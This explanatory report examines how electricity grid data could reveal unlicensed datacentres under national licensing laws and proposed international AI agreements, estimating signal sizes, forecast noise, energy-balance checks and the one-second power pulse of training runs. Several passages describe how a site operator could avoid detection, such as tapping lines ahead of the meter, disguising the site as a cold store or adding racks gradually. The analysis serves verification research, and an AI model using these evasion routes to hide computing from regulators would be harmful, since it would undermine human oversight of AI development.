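# Finding unlicensed datacentres through electricity grid monitoring: signal strength, confounds and limits

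## What is an unlicensed datacentre, and why look for it in the electricity supply?

An unlicensed datacentre is a computing site that operates without a licence or declaration required by law or an international agreement, whether or not anyone is hiding it. Grid monitoring has been proposed as a way to find such sites because a large computing site must use a lot of electricity, and electricity is usually metered for billing. A regulator might use those measurements to enforce a domestic licensing law, and a government might use them to check whether another country is keeping an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). People have tried similar methods to find indoor cannabis farms, unlicensed cryptocurrency mines and secret uranium enrichment plants.

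### What a datacentre contains, and why it draws so much power

The Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) defines a datacentre, for licensing purposes, as a structure or group of structures housing the servers and network equipment that store, process and move data, together with the machinery that distributes power to them and controls their environment, mostly by cooling. Sands' *Data Centre Regulation*, a Norwegian law firm's guide, gives a range of sizes from a small room with a few racks of servers to halls with hundreds of cabinets. In a datacentre built for AI, most of the power goes to accelerators, chips designed for the repetitive arithmetic of training and running AI models. Their capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

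An operator has little room to reduce a datacentre's power draw. Every operation on a chip uses energy, which ends up as heat, and pumps and fans use more electricity to remove that heat. Newer chips do more work per unit of energy, and an operator can run chips slowly or leave them idle, but that leaves expensive hardware underused.

How much the cooling adds depends on the site. Facility power, meaning everything a site draws including cooling and losses, is typically about 1.3 times the power of the computing equipment alone. This ratio is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). The 1.3 figure is based on Singapore's requirements. Lee (2026) reports in *Data centre operators seek adequate time to meet green targets* that Singapore required a PUE of 1.3 from the operators it chose in 2023 and 1.25 from those it chose in August 2026. Sands says cooling systems often use as much energy as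 the servers, which would double the consumption, but that looks too high for a modern facility.

Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity at a given moment, in megawatts (MW); grid engineers call it the load. Energy is the total over a period, in megawatt-hours (MWh). A site that draws 1 MW around the clock uses 24 MWh a day, and so does a factory that draws 4 MW for six hours and then shuts for the day. If a bill lists only the month's energy, a reader can't tell these two sites apart.

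A site's capacity is the most power it could draw. Singapore had over 1,600 MW of datacentre capacity in September 2026, and its datacentres used about 6.5 million MWh in 2024, according to a minister's figures in *陈杰豪：数据中心不求容量越多越好 重在创造更大价值* (Lianhe Zaobao, a Chinese-language newspaper in Singapore). That energy use averages roughly 740 MW over the year. The two figures are from different years, and the capacity includes 200 MW that the government awarded only in August 2026. Even so, the sites probably drew well below their capacity.

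### How electricity reaches a site, and who keeps the records

Power stations feed the transmission network, which carries electricity over long distances at high voltage. Substations lower the voltage and send the power out along feeders, which are medium-voltage lines that each serve a group of local consumers. A small transformer near the building lowers the voltage again, and the electricity enters through a meter. Large consumers skip some of these steps. A site drawing several megawatts usually takes medium-voltage power straight from a feeder, or has a feeder to itself, while a site drawing a hundred megawatts or more normally connects to the transmission network.

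The transmission operator measures flows through its substations every few seconds to keep supply and demand in balance, but each figure is a total for all customers downstream. The local utility logs the current on its feeders, typically every few minutes. There is often no measurement at the small transformers. The meter is the first point where a reading covers only one customer. Older meters hold only a running total, which the utility reads every month or so. Smart meters store interval data, which are readings taken every few minutes to an hour.

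A large consumer also leaves a record before it draws any power, because it has to apply for a grid connection and say how much power it wants and usually what for. According to *Norway reins in data centre industry amid AI boom* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Norway's national grid operator Statnett had received applications for 26,000 MW of new capacity by early November 2026, and datacentres accounted for 75% of the requests. Statnett could identify the datacentres because the applicants had declared what they were.

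### Where the law already requires a licence or a register

A datacentre can be unlicensed only where the law requires a licence, and many countries don't require one. Singapore has one of the clearest laws. Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026, and Lee expects operators to need their licences by mid-2027. The law requires a licence for datacentres with a "critical IT load" of at least 3 MW, which CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* compares to the demand of a major suburban mall. Co-location sites, which house other firms' computers, and cloud datacentres need a further licence from 10 MW. About 70 datacentres come under the law. Anyone who operates one without a licence faces a fine of up to S$100,000, plus up to S$10,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction. Licence-holders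 face much larger maximum penalties for most breaches, which CNA puts at S$1 million or 10% of annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Critical IT load, as used in the Singapore law, is the power a site is designed to supply to computing equipment, and utility meters don't record it. At a PUE of 1.3, a 3 MW site would draw about 3.9 MW from the grid when full. It would draw far less when half empty, but would still need the licence. The law also exempts some operators, including the government on its own premises and universities that run a datacentre for research, and their sites can look the same on the grid as one that is breaking the law.

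Norway started by requiring datacentres to register. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Forskrift om datasenter* (2024), a regulation from the digital ministry, took effect on 1 January 2025 and applies from 0.5 MW. Operators must register before they open and state the site's location, the power they have subscribed to and the share of their electricity that will go to mining cryptocurrency. (Mining computers compete to add transactions to a shared ledger in return for new coins.) A firm that fails to register risks a penalty of up to 5% of its turnover. The Norwegian government's *Høringsnotat*, a consultation paper for the rules, explains that the authorities needed an overview of the country's datacentres, including cryptocurrency mines.

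On 9 November 2026 the Norwegian government went further and announced a licensing scheme. Statnett stopped reserving grid connections for new datacentres the same day, and TechRadar's *We want data centers in Norway, but we can’t have all types* reports that the halt should last until at least August 2027. New cryptocurrency mines were already under a temporary ban. Rystad Energy's *Norway Hits the Brakes on Its Data Center Boom* counts six operating mines with about 200 MW between them, and some of their operators are converting to AI. A mine that converts changes its legal category but keeps its grid connection and perhaps its power draw.

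Texas registers only very large cryptocurrency mines. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1929* required the state's utility regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, to set up the register for the area served by ERCOT, which operates the grid covering most of the state. The commission set the threshold at 75 MW and included only mines that can interrupt at least a tenth of their peak demand. The National Law Review's *Texas PUC Finalizes Registration Rule for Large Miners of Bitcoin* (2025) gives 1 February 2025 as the registration deadline for mines already operating. The motive was grid reliability, and the commission's chairman argued in a statement printed by Power Magazine that the regulator and ERCOT must know "the location and power needs of virtual currency miners". The commission keeps the register confidential, so outside researchers and foreign governments cannot use it.

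Elsewhere the rules are new or unfinished. Mozambique's first regime for registering and licensing datacentres came into force on 31 March 2026, according to PLMJ's *New framework for data centres and cloud computing services*, and Afriwise's *Approval of the Data Center Regulation* notes that existing sites have a year to comply. In Britain, a bill that was before Parliament in March 2026 would give operators in scope three months to notify the regulator, according to a UK government policy paper. Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* says the notifications would go to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which would also carry out inspections. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* reports that Spain and Australia are drafting datacentre laws and that Thailand froze approvals for new projects in 2026. The European Union requires datacentres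 to report energy use, but this is not a licence.

### What AI agreements would require

The laws above deal with resilience, the environment and the strain on the grid. Other proposals, none of them in force, would control computing because of what advanced AI systems might do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight of them. Four set thresholds, which are based on computing power rather than the megawatts used in the national laws. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) would require a licence above 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 100 H100-equivalents, and prohibit anything above 10¹⁹. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets both limits ten times higher. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would require monitoring rather than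 a licence, starting at 16 H100 chips.

An H100-equivalent draws very roughly a kilowatt, so the lower of the two licensing thresholds is around 0.1 MW. Norway's register starts at 0.5 MW. Even a complete national register of the kind that exists today would therefore leave out sites that would need a licence under some of the proposed agreements.

### Energy monitoring as a way to check

Tracing the chips is the obvious alternative to monitoring electricity, and it partly works. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research institute Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns a chip isn't enough to locate it, and Epoch AI identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips. Its survey covered only large facilities, so a more thorough one would identify more of them.

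*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring among ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and "unauthorized data centers", meaning sites that exceed an agreed limit on computing capacity or networking. The method has a passive form, in which a state obtains grid data by espionage, and an active form, in which it uses devices to measure activity on the grid. The observer measures the energy that reaches a datacentre, uses it to estimate how many operations the site has performed, and compares the implied size with the permitted one. Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations and that the conversion from energy to operations needs more research. They also note that a datacentre could evade the method if its energy use were masked or if it were placed inside a power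 plant.

Wasil and colleagues' calculation starts with a datacentre whose location the observer already knows, a limitation their caveat doesn't cover. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accounting for what known datacentres are doing from establishing that nobody has a hidden one. Wasil and colleagues' method suits the first task much better, because in the second the observer has no site to measure yet and has to pick one consumer out of everyone on the grid. The precedent they offer, economists' comparisons of China's reported growth with its energy consumption, has the same weakness, because a discrepancy in a national total doesn't show where a particular building is.

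Researchers also disagree about whether the method needs permission. Wasil and colleagues class energy monitoring among "national technical means", the methods a state can use without the other side's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten write that power monitoring requires the utility's cooperation and is therefore of limited use against an unwilling state. They seem to be right about routine searching. A state could steal grid data without consent, but it would have to succeed repeatedly to keep the data current.

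### Who is looking, and whether anyone is hiding

The utility has the best access. It holds the connection agreement, the meter readings and the feeder logs, and it can normally send someone to inspect the meter. But it is concerned with payment and the safety of its equipment, so it has little reason to ask how a customer who pays for 5 MW uses the power.

A national regulator starts with less data but more authority. In Singapore, an officer with reason to believe that a site may be a datacentre can order the operator to supply the information needed to determine whether it is. An operator who ignores the order without a reasonable excuse and keeps running commits an offence. A list of large grid connections with no matching licence could give the officer the reason needed to issue the order.

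A foreign state has neither the files nor the authority. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect satellite imagery and intelligence work to show the broad shape of another country's activities, such as its investment in power infrastructure, but to be of limited use for learning what the computers are doing. Satellite images show a new power station or transmission line, but not a meter reading.

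How hard an unlicensed datacentre is to find also depends a great deal on whether its operator is trying to hide it. Suppose a Norwegian firm was running a datacentre before 2025 and missed the July 2025 registration deadline for existing sites. It has an ordinary metered connection and a contract in its own name, and it pays its bills. An official could find it just by comparing the grid company's customer list with the public register. An operator who wants to stay hidden could tell the utility that the building is a cold store, tap the line ahead of the meter, spread the machines over many addresses or generate power on site.

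Koopmanschap and Barten judge that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable, chiefly from satellite images, if nobody tries to conceal them. With concealment, they cannot rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they stress that this figure is very uncertain. Detection is hardest when a government hides its own datacentre, because the utility and the regulator are then likely to side with it. That leaves the foreign state to find the site, and it has the worst access of the three.

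## How large is the signal, and where on the grid does it show?

A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents draws between one and two megawatts. That is at least a fifth of the load on a feeder serving about 5,000 homes, but only a few thousandths of a percent of demand in a country the size of Britain. Whether anyone would notice depends on how much the surrounding load normally varies and whether the operator pays for the electricity.

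### From chips to megawatts

NVIDIA gives a maximum power draw of 10.2 kW for its DGX H100, a server with eight H100 chips. The figure covers the whole machine, including its ordinary processors, network cards, storage and fans. Dividing by eight gives 1.275 kW per H100. Cooling and losses raise this by the usual factor of about 1.3, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) also gives. Each H100 therefore adds about 1.66 kW to what the site takes from the grid:

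10.2 kW ÷ 8 × 1.3 ≈ 1.66 kW

This is an upper figure, because servers don't always run at their rated maximum. The rating itself is also slightly uncertain. NVIDIA's specification lists a heat output of 38,557 BTU an hour, or 11.3 kW, which is about a tenth more than the rated power. A server can't give off more heat than the electricity it takes in, so one of the two numbers must be wrong.

Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounded 1 kW per H100-equivalent. They cite an NVIDIA datasheet for the same server, so they seem to have rounded down and left out cooling. At the maximum rating, their site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw nearly 17 MW rather than 10 MW, but a site that averaged 60% of its maximum draw would use almost exactly 1 kW per chip. The rounded figure is more cautious for judging a detection method because it assumes a weaker signal.

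The table converts the capacity thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten collected into power, using both figures.

| Threshold | H100-equivalents | What it would trigger | Power at 1 kW each | Power at 1.66 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100 chips | 16 | Monitoring (Scher and colleagues) | 16 kW | 27 kW |
| 10¹⁷ operations a second | 100 | Licence (*A Narrow Path*) | 100 kW | 170 kW |
| 10¹⁸ operations a second | 1,000 | Licence (*Keep the Future Human*) | 1 MW | 1.7 MW |
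| 10¹⁹ operations a second | 10,000 | Prohibition (*A Narrow Path*) | 10 MW | 17 MW |
| 10²⁰ operations a second | 100,000 | Prohibition (*Keep the Future Human*) | 100 MW | 170 MW |

The lowest threshold, sixteen H100s, is a very small load. These GPUs fill two servers, or half of a typical rack in NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications*, a design guide for datacentres. The two servers draw 20.4 kW at their peak, so a single 32-amp three-phase circuit, which the guide rates at 21 kW, could just about run them. Sevlian and Rajagopal (2014), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting*, analysed a year of meter data from Californian customers and found that the average small or medium-sized business drew about 9 kW. Sixteen H100s with their cooling would use about as much as three of those businesses.

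Some of the proposed limits don't convert to a power draw. Koopmanschap and Barten list limits on the total number of operations in a training run as well as on operations per second, and the lowest total at which a run would be prohibited outright is 10²⁴. At full speed, 1,000 H100s would reach that total in about 12 days and 100 H100s in about 116 days. Both runs would use roughly 460 MWh at 1.66 kW per chip, but the slower one would draw a tenth of the power, so an operator who can wait can break this kind of limit with a much weaker signal on the grid. Real training runs fall short of full speed, so they take longer and use more energy.

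### Newer chips shrink the signal

The thresholds are set in operations, and each generation of chips does more operations for the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a page that tracks one of Google's AI sites in Nebraska, shows this unusually clearly because the buildings there are so alike. Epoch AI estimates that each building supplies about 79 MW to computing equipment. The first, which opened in April 2024, holds about 40,000 H100-equivalents. The third, which Epoch AI assumes opened in June 2026, added about 111,000. Epoch AI projects that a fifth building will add about 401,000 in July 2028, about ten times as many as the first for the same power.

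For the site as a whole, Epoch AI gives 199,000 H100-equivalents at 237 MW in September 2026 and projects 904,000 at 395 MW in 2028. Power per H100-equivalent falls from about 1.2 kW to 0.44 kW. Adding the usual overhead for cooling and losses raises these figures to about 1.5 kW and 0.57 kW.

The later numbers are much less secure than the earlier ones. Google hadn't started building the fourth and fifth buildings in May 2026. Epoch AI expects them because enough land has been cleared, and it has to assume which chips they will hold. The fall up to 2026, from about 2 kW to 1.2 kW in a little over two years, doesn't depend on those guesses, though it is an estimate from satellite images and permits. Epoch AI also counts operations at a lower precision than the 10¹⁵ figure for an H100 uses. Under a law that used the higher precision, the ratios would be the same only if the newer chips had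 improved equally at both precisions.

If the projection for the fifth building holds, an H100-equivalent will need about 0.2 kW for the computing equipment and 0.26 kW with overhead. A site at the prohibition threshold of 10¹⁹ operations a second would then draw 2.6 MW, and one at the licence threshold of 10¹⁷ would draw 26 kW. The larger site would have a critical IT load of 2 MW, below the 3 MW at which Singapore requires a licence, so a megawatt threshold that looks strict today could miss a site that one of the AI proposals would ban.

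New chips matter less if an agreement controls who gets them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the parties tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, hidden sites could contain only chips that were already in circulation when the agreement began. Those chips would keep drawing as much power as they do now, so the signal from a hidden site of a given capacity would stop shrinking. Without such tracking, anyone screening electricity data has to lower, every year or two, the power level they look for.

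The equipment is also getting denser. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the power draw of an NVIDIA NVL72, a rack with 72 of the newer Blackwell chips, at over 100 kW, against about 10 kW for a rack in an ordinary datacentre. The NVL72 takes up only about half a square metre of floor, so floor area is a poor guide to how much power a building might use.

### Lost in the national total

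To notice an extra load, an observer has to know what the load would have been without it. Grid operators already forecast demand, and the typical error of those forecasts is a fair measure of the noise.

The *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) from NESO, Britain's system operator, gives an average error of 813 MW for its day-ahead forecast of national demand in July 2026, when demand ranged from 12.9 to 31.0 GW. A 10 MW site is 0.03% of a 30 GW system and about 1% of that error. July's error was high, partly because NESO was moving its computer systems, but the site would still be only about 1.5% of the 682 MW average error that NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026) gives for the year to March 2026. The same report gives a worst single error of 5.5 GW in March.

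Averaging the forecast errors over a month would reduce them, but not enough to reveal the site's steady load. If the errors are normally distributed, an average miss of 813 MW implies a standard deviation of about 1,000 MW. Even if the errors in all 1,488 half-hours of July were independent, the monthly average would still be uncertain by about 26 MW, which is more than the site's load. In fact they aren't independent. NESO attributes much of the error to solar forecasts, and a wrong cloud forecast affects many half-hours in a row. If only the days are independent of each other, the uncertainty is about 180 MW.

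Averaging is also limited because forecasting models start from recent demand, so after some weeks the new site's consumption becomes part of the baseline and no longer causes forecast error. The analyst would have to compare demand with a model from before the site opened, and the difference would then include every other change in the country's electricity use since that date.

Only a very large datacentre would stand out in demand figures. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater, the largest datacentre it knows of in planning, will need 3.3 GW, equal to about 9% of Britain's power and four times NESO's average error in July. But a foreign government could notice a building project on that scale without demand figures.

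### Clearer further down the grid

The noise shrinks when the utility measures a smaller group of customers, but not in proportion, because small groups' demand is harder to predict. Sevlian and Rajagopal measured this effect using data on more than 180,000 customers of Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility. They drew random groups of between one and 100,000 homes, forecast each group's demand an hour ahead, and compared the error with the group's average load. The relative error fell as the groups grew, until the load reached about 2 MW. Beyond that it stayed at roughly 2%.

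They explain this by dividing electricity use into a private part and a shared part. Households decide independently when to run the washing machine, so these variations mostly cancel out in a large group. On a hot afternoon, everyone turns on the air conditioning together, and adding more households doesn't cancel that out, so the private part dominates in small groups and the shared part in large ones.

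Sevlian, Patel and Rajagopal (2014), in *Distribution System Load and Forecast Model*, fitted the same kind of curve to forecasts made a day ahead:

relative error (%) = √(3562/W + 41.9)

Here W is the group's average load in kilowatts. The first term is the private part, which shrinks as W grows, and the second is the shared part, which keeps the error from falling below about 6.5%. For a feeder whose customers draw 5 MW, the formula gives an error of 6.5%, or 0.33 MW. A 1 MW datacentre on that feeder adds 20% to the load, three times the typical error.

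The next table repeats this calculation for each level of the grid. The last three columns give the site's power divided by the typical day-ahead error, so the site stands out where the value is well above 1 and doesn't where it is well below 1. The British row uses NESO's published average, and the other rows use the formula from Sevlian and colleagues.

| Where the operator measures | Load of the other customers | Typical error | 10 MW site | 1 MW site | 100 kW site |
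|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 30 GW | 813 MW | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Large substation | 50 MW | 3.2 MW | 3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Feeder | 5 MW | 0.33 MW | has its own line | 3 | 0.3 |
| Small transformer | 100 kW | 9 kW | too large | too large | 11 |

As a rule of thumb, a site stands out clearly in a day-ahead comparison when it adds about a fifth to the load of the other customers behind the same measuring point. A 100 kW site meets this test if the other customers together draw no more than about 500 kW. Sites at the lower licensing threshold are therefore easiest to see at small transformers, where many grids have no measuring instruments.

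These numbers are rough. Sevlian and colleagues apply the formula only to loads below about 1 MW. They saw the error level off above that, and the feeder and substation rows assume that it stays level. The studies that Sevlian and Rajagopal reviewed report errors of only 1% to 2% for large substations, and at that level a 1 MW site would be about as large as the noise instead of being hidden by it. But Sevlian and colleagues fitted the formula to randomly assembled loads in a single Californian climate zone, and a real feeder may be less regular. *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand* (2018) studied 100 real low-voltage feeders and found that the error fell with size much as expected on 88 of them. Of the twelve that fitted the curve less well, seven had very large overnight demand, probably from storage heaters, and five had larger errors that the study couldn't explain. A utility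 that looked for unusual feeders would therefore flag some that have no datacentre.

Detection also depends on how the site starts up. An hour-ahead forecast is more accurate than a day-ahead one, and Sevlian and Rajagopal's curve implies an hour-ahead error of about 2.5%, or 0.12 MW, on the 5 MW feeder. If an operator switched on a whole 1 MW site at once, the load would jump by eight times that error, but the forecast uses the latest readings, so it would adjust within an hour or so. If the operator added one rack at a time, no single step would stand out, because a rack of four DGX H100 servers with its cooling draws about 53 kW, less than half the error. The load would rise gradually over weeks, as it does in a neighbourhood where people are buying electric cars.

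### Power sent in minus power billed

Utilities can also use the same measurements without a forecast. They subtract the total recorded by customers' meters from the electricity that went into the feeder, and look at what is left. According to *A Privacy-Preserving Energy Theft Detection Model for Effective Demand-Response Management* (2023), utilities traditionally caught electricity thieves this way. Smart meters let them do it in close to real time.

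Some of the difference is innocent. Wires and transformers turn part of the electricity into heat, and engineers call this the technical loss. The rest is the non-technical loss, meaning electricity that the utility delivered but didn't bill, mostly because of theft or faulty meters:

non-technical loss = energy sent in − energy billed − technical loss

In *Privacy-Preserving Electricity Theft Detection based on Blockchain* (2023), the utility suspects theft in an area if the transformer reading exceeds the total of the customers' readings, the calculated technical loss and a margin for error in that calculation. *Efficient Power Theft Detection for Residential Consumers Using Mean Shift Data Mining* (2019) applied a similar comparison to two distribution lines separately and traced a theft to one of them.

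This method avoids most of the noise in the forecasts. A heatwave raises the feeder reading and the combined readings of the customers' meters by the same amount, so it drops out of the difference. Measurement error remains, and the technical loss is the difficult part. *Minimizing Electricity Theft using Smart Meters in AMI* (Anas, Javaid and colleagues, 2012) describes technical losses as easy to calculate and points out that a utility has to know them before it can work out the non-technical ones. The calculation is easy if the utility has accurate records of its wires and of who is connected where, but real records contain mistakes. If the utility lists a customer on the wrong feeder, that customer's consumption shows up as a loss on one feeder and a surplus on another.

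Suppose the paying customers on a feeder draw 5 MW and the wires lose 0.2 MW. A datacentre then taps the line ahead of its meter and draws another 1 MW. Losses in a wire grow with the square of the current, so a 20% increase in flow raises them by 44%, to about 0.29 MW, and the feeder now carries 6.29 MW. A utility that still assumes losses of 0.2 MW finds 1.09 MW unaccounted for. If its feeder meter is accurate to 1%, its estimate of technical losses is off by a quarter, and the two errors are independent, they combine to about 80 kW. The 1 MW site stands out clearly, a 100 kW site is marginal, and 16 H100s drawing 27 kW don't show up. These accuracy figures are assumptions, and on a badly documented network the errors could be several times larger.

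A positive result identifies the feeder, but not the building or what the electricity is used for, and ordinary theft is common. *A Privacy-Preserving Energy Theft Detection Model for Effective Demand-Response Management* repeats an estimate that theft costs $1 billion to $6 billion a year in Britain and the United States combined. At an assumed price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would be a constant 0.8 to 4.6 GW, enough to supply many datacentres. A thief can also bypass the meter for only part of the supply. The operator of the datacentre in the example could pose as a workshop, pay for 100 kW and take the other 900 kW unmetered, and the bill would look normal.

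Unlicensed cryptocurrency miners often steal their electricity, and a later section covers how utilities find them. The operator of an unlicensed AI datacentre whose main worry is the licensing authority would do better to pay, because theft saves little compared with the rest of the site's cost and creates a discrepancy that the utility has a financial reason to investigate. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or $44 million for a site with 1 MW of servers. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity for that site, including cooling, costs about $1.7 million, or 4% of the capital cost.

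A site that pays for its electricity leaves no gap in the energy balance, because its consumption appears in both totals. Forecast error hardly matters either, because the utility has a meter on the site that records its whole load and nobody else's. At 1 MW or 10 MW, the site would rank among the utility's largest customers. But the size of the load doesn't show what the electricity is used for. The account may be in the name of a cold store or a plastics factory, and a meter reading of 1 MW is the same whether the electricity runs compressors or computers. Any further clue in the meter data has to come from how the load changes from hour to hour.

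## Can the pattern of power use identify computing?

A datacentre's load has a characteristic pattern on three timescales. Over days, it is high and nearly constant. Over seconds, a large training run makes it rise and fall, often about once a second. Within each cycle of the alternating current, the power supplies distort the waveform. Utilities routinely record only the daily pattern, which many other businesses share. The rise and fall during a training run is far more distinctive, but few grid meters are fast enough to record it, and equipment that operators install to protect the grid can remove it.

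### Over days, a high and flat load

The usual measure of flatness is the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power:

load factor = energy used ÷ (peak power × hours in the period)

The factory from the first section, which runs for six hours a day, has a load factor of 0.25. A site that peaks at 1 MW and uses 684 MWh in a 30-day month has a load factor of 0.95. Utilities usually charge large customers for their peak as well as their energy, so bills often list both. Hourly readings add detail, such as whether the load falls at night or at weekends. Most large customers in rich countries have a meter that stores these readings.

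How flat the load is depends on what the computers do. A training run continues day and night, often for weeks. Serving users (inference) follows the users' day. *Information Is Power*, Maksimov's advocacy paper on datacentre reporting, describes inference as steadier from second to second than training but higher in busy hours than in quiet ones. Power use varies little at smaller conventional datacentres, which run services such as banking and social media. The paper gives no measured daily curves, so it's hard to say how far the inference load falls at night. An operator can also fill the quiet hours with non-urgent work.

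Cryptocurrency mines run at full capacity too, but many switch off when electricity is expensive. A steady load that drops sharply in the most expensive hours therefore suggests a mine, although an AI operator with a contract to cut its demand at those times could produce the same pattern.

Cooling also causes some variation in power use. A site with 1 MW of computing equipment and the usual 0.3 MW of overhead would use about 12% less power at night if cooler air halved the overhead. An observer could easily mistake that dip for a small daily cycle in the computing.

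### Over seconds, the pulse of a training run

A faster meter shows the same training site's power use repeatedly dropping and recovering. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) explain the cause in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. Training runs in short steps. In each step, every chip processes its own share of the data, and then all the chips exchange results before any of them can begin the next step. A chip draws close to its maximum power while it calculates and close to its idle power while it waits. Because thousands of chips pause together, their dips in power add up, whereas the rises and falls in thousands of households' power use mostly cancel out.

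Choukse and colleagues recorded the power use of a large training job on racks of DGX H100 servers. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or from one pulse every five seconds to three pulses a second. Power dips for longer when the system saves its progress or recovers from a fault.

*EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for training racks, reports that an H100's power draw drops by about 80% within milliseconds. The whole site's draw drops by a smaller share, because the other server components and the cooling don't follow the chips so closely. An H100 in these servers draws up to 700 W, so 1,000 of them would swing by about 0.56 MW, a third of the 1.66 MW the site draws at full power. On the previous section's 5 MW feeder, that swing would equal 11% of the other customers' load and repeat about once a second. Choukse and colleagues warn that such swings can make lights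 flicker, so neighbours on a weak line might notice them before the utility does.

The pulse depends on many chips waiting for one another. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a single A100, an older NVIDIA chip, and found that the pulse changed its power draw of about 370 W by only 0.4%. Neither they nor Choukse and colleagues measured a job using 16 or 100 chips, the sizes at which some proposed AI agreements would begin to apply.

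Other computing doesn't produce a comparable regular rhythm in power use. An inference system keeps adding and removing requests, which spreads its power variations over many frequencies. General cloud work consists of unrelated jobs with no common rhythm, and mining computers don't have to wait for one another after each calculation.

There is less public evidence of the pulse on the grid itself. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) argues that the synchronised power step at the racks also appears at substations and the grid connection, because the whole job moves in lockstep. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites grid monitoring reports that link AI datacentres to oscillations near 1 Hz, but adds that real measurements from the newest datacentres aren't public. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026)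 also lacked real-world data.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, reports in its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that it has observed "significant oscillations" that develop within seconds. It treats them as a risk from computing loads, but doesn't name a site or give a size there.

Choukse and colleagues write that several utilities have documented the effects of synchronised computing. They cite a 2019 NERC report, which they also cite for an oscillation of about 200 MW that began at a faulty power station in Florida. That oscillation stopped when operators took the unit out of service, which shows that operators can trace an oscillation to its source, but not that anyone has found a datacentre this way.

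### Can software tell training from other work?

Several studies have tried to classify computing from its power use. Their results depend heavily on where they measured.

The most accurate measurements come from right beside the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, on models it hadn't seen. Training stood out mainly because the signal is quieter at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) refitted the same classifier to 300 new traces and scored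 slightly lower, 0.933 against 0.955 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

These results don't apply to grid monitoring. The probe doesn't respond to anything slower than 34 Hz, so it can't detect the one-second pulse and relies on much faster variations. Rack power supplies smooth out much of this variation, and Choukse and colleagues note that designers normally intend even 50-millisecond power spikes to stay inside the rack. Gargiulo and Kulp also needed physical access to the machine. They describe an earlier study by Rahman and Tajdari that reached 98.2% accuracy with only one reading a second, but those readings included temperature and other data besides power, and they came from the chip's own sensors, so an operator who controls the software could falsify them.

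Kimpson and colleagues come closest to what a grid search would need, because they ask what a single meter on a whole facility could detect. They had no recordings from such a meter, so they simulated them using the model of AI training from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. In that model, power pulses at 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, dropping by roughly 30% while the chips synchronise.

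A real pulse doesn't keep perfect time. One overheated chip or congested network link can slow every step for minutes, and a test for a single fixed frequency then loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from passive sonar. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame. Then it searches for the path through the frames with the highest score:

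V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the frequency band that the path occupies in frame j, and L is the logarithm of that band's strength relative to the median band in the same frame. The second sum subtracts one point for each 0.0625 Hz-wide band that the path moves between frames. A slowly drifting pulse keeps a high score because the path following it crosses few bands, while a path joining random peaks loses points as it jumps between them. In one simulated recording of inference, the best path scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

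The method detected at least 96% of training runs and raised a false alarm in 1% of the recordings without one. A conventional test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of the runs with a steady pulse but only 23% once the pulse drifted by 0.4 Hz. Most of the disguises that Kimpson and colleagues tested either failed or made training considerably more expensive.

The meter doesn't have to be specialised, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second was just as bad, because the high and low halves of a one-second pulse cancel out. A meter that sharply filters out fast variations before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second.

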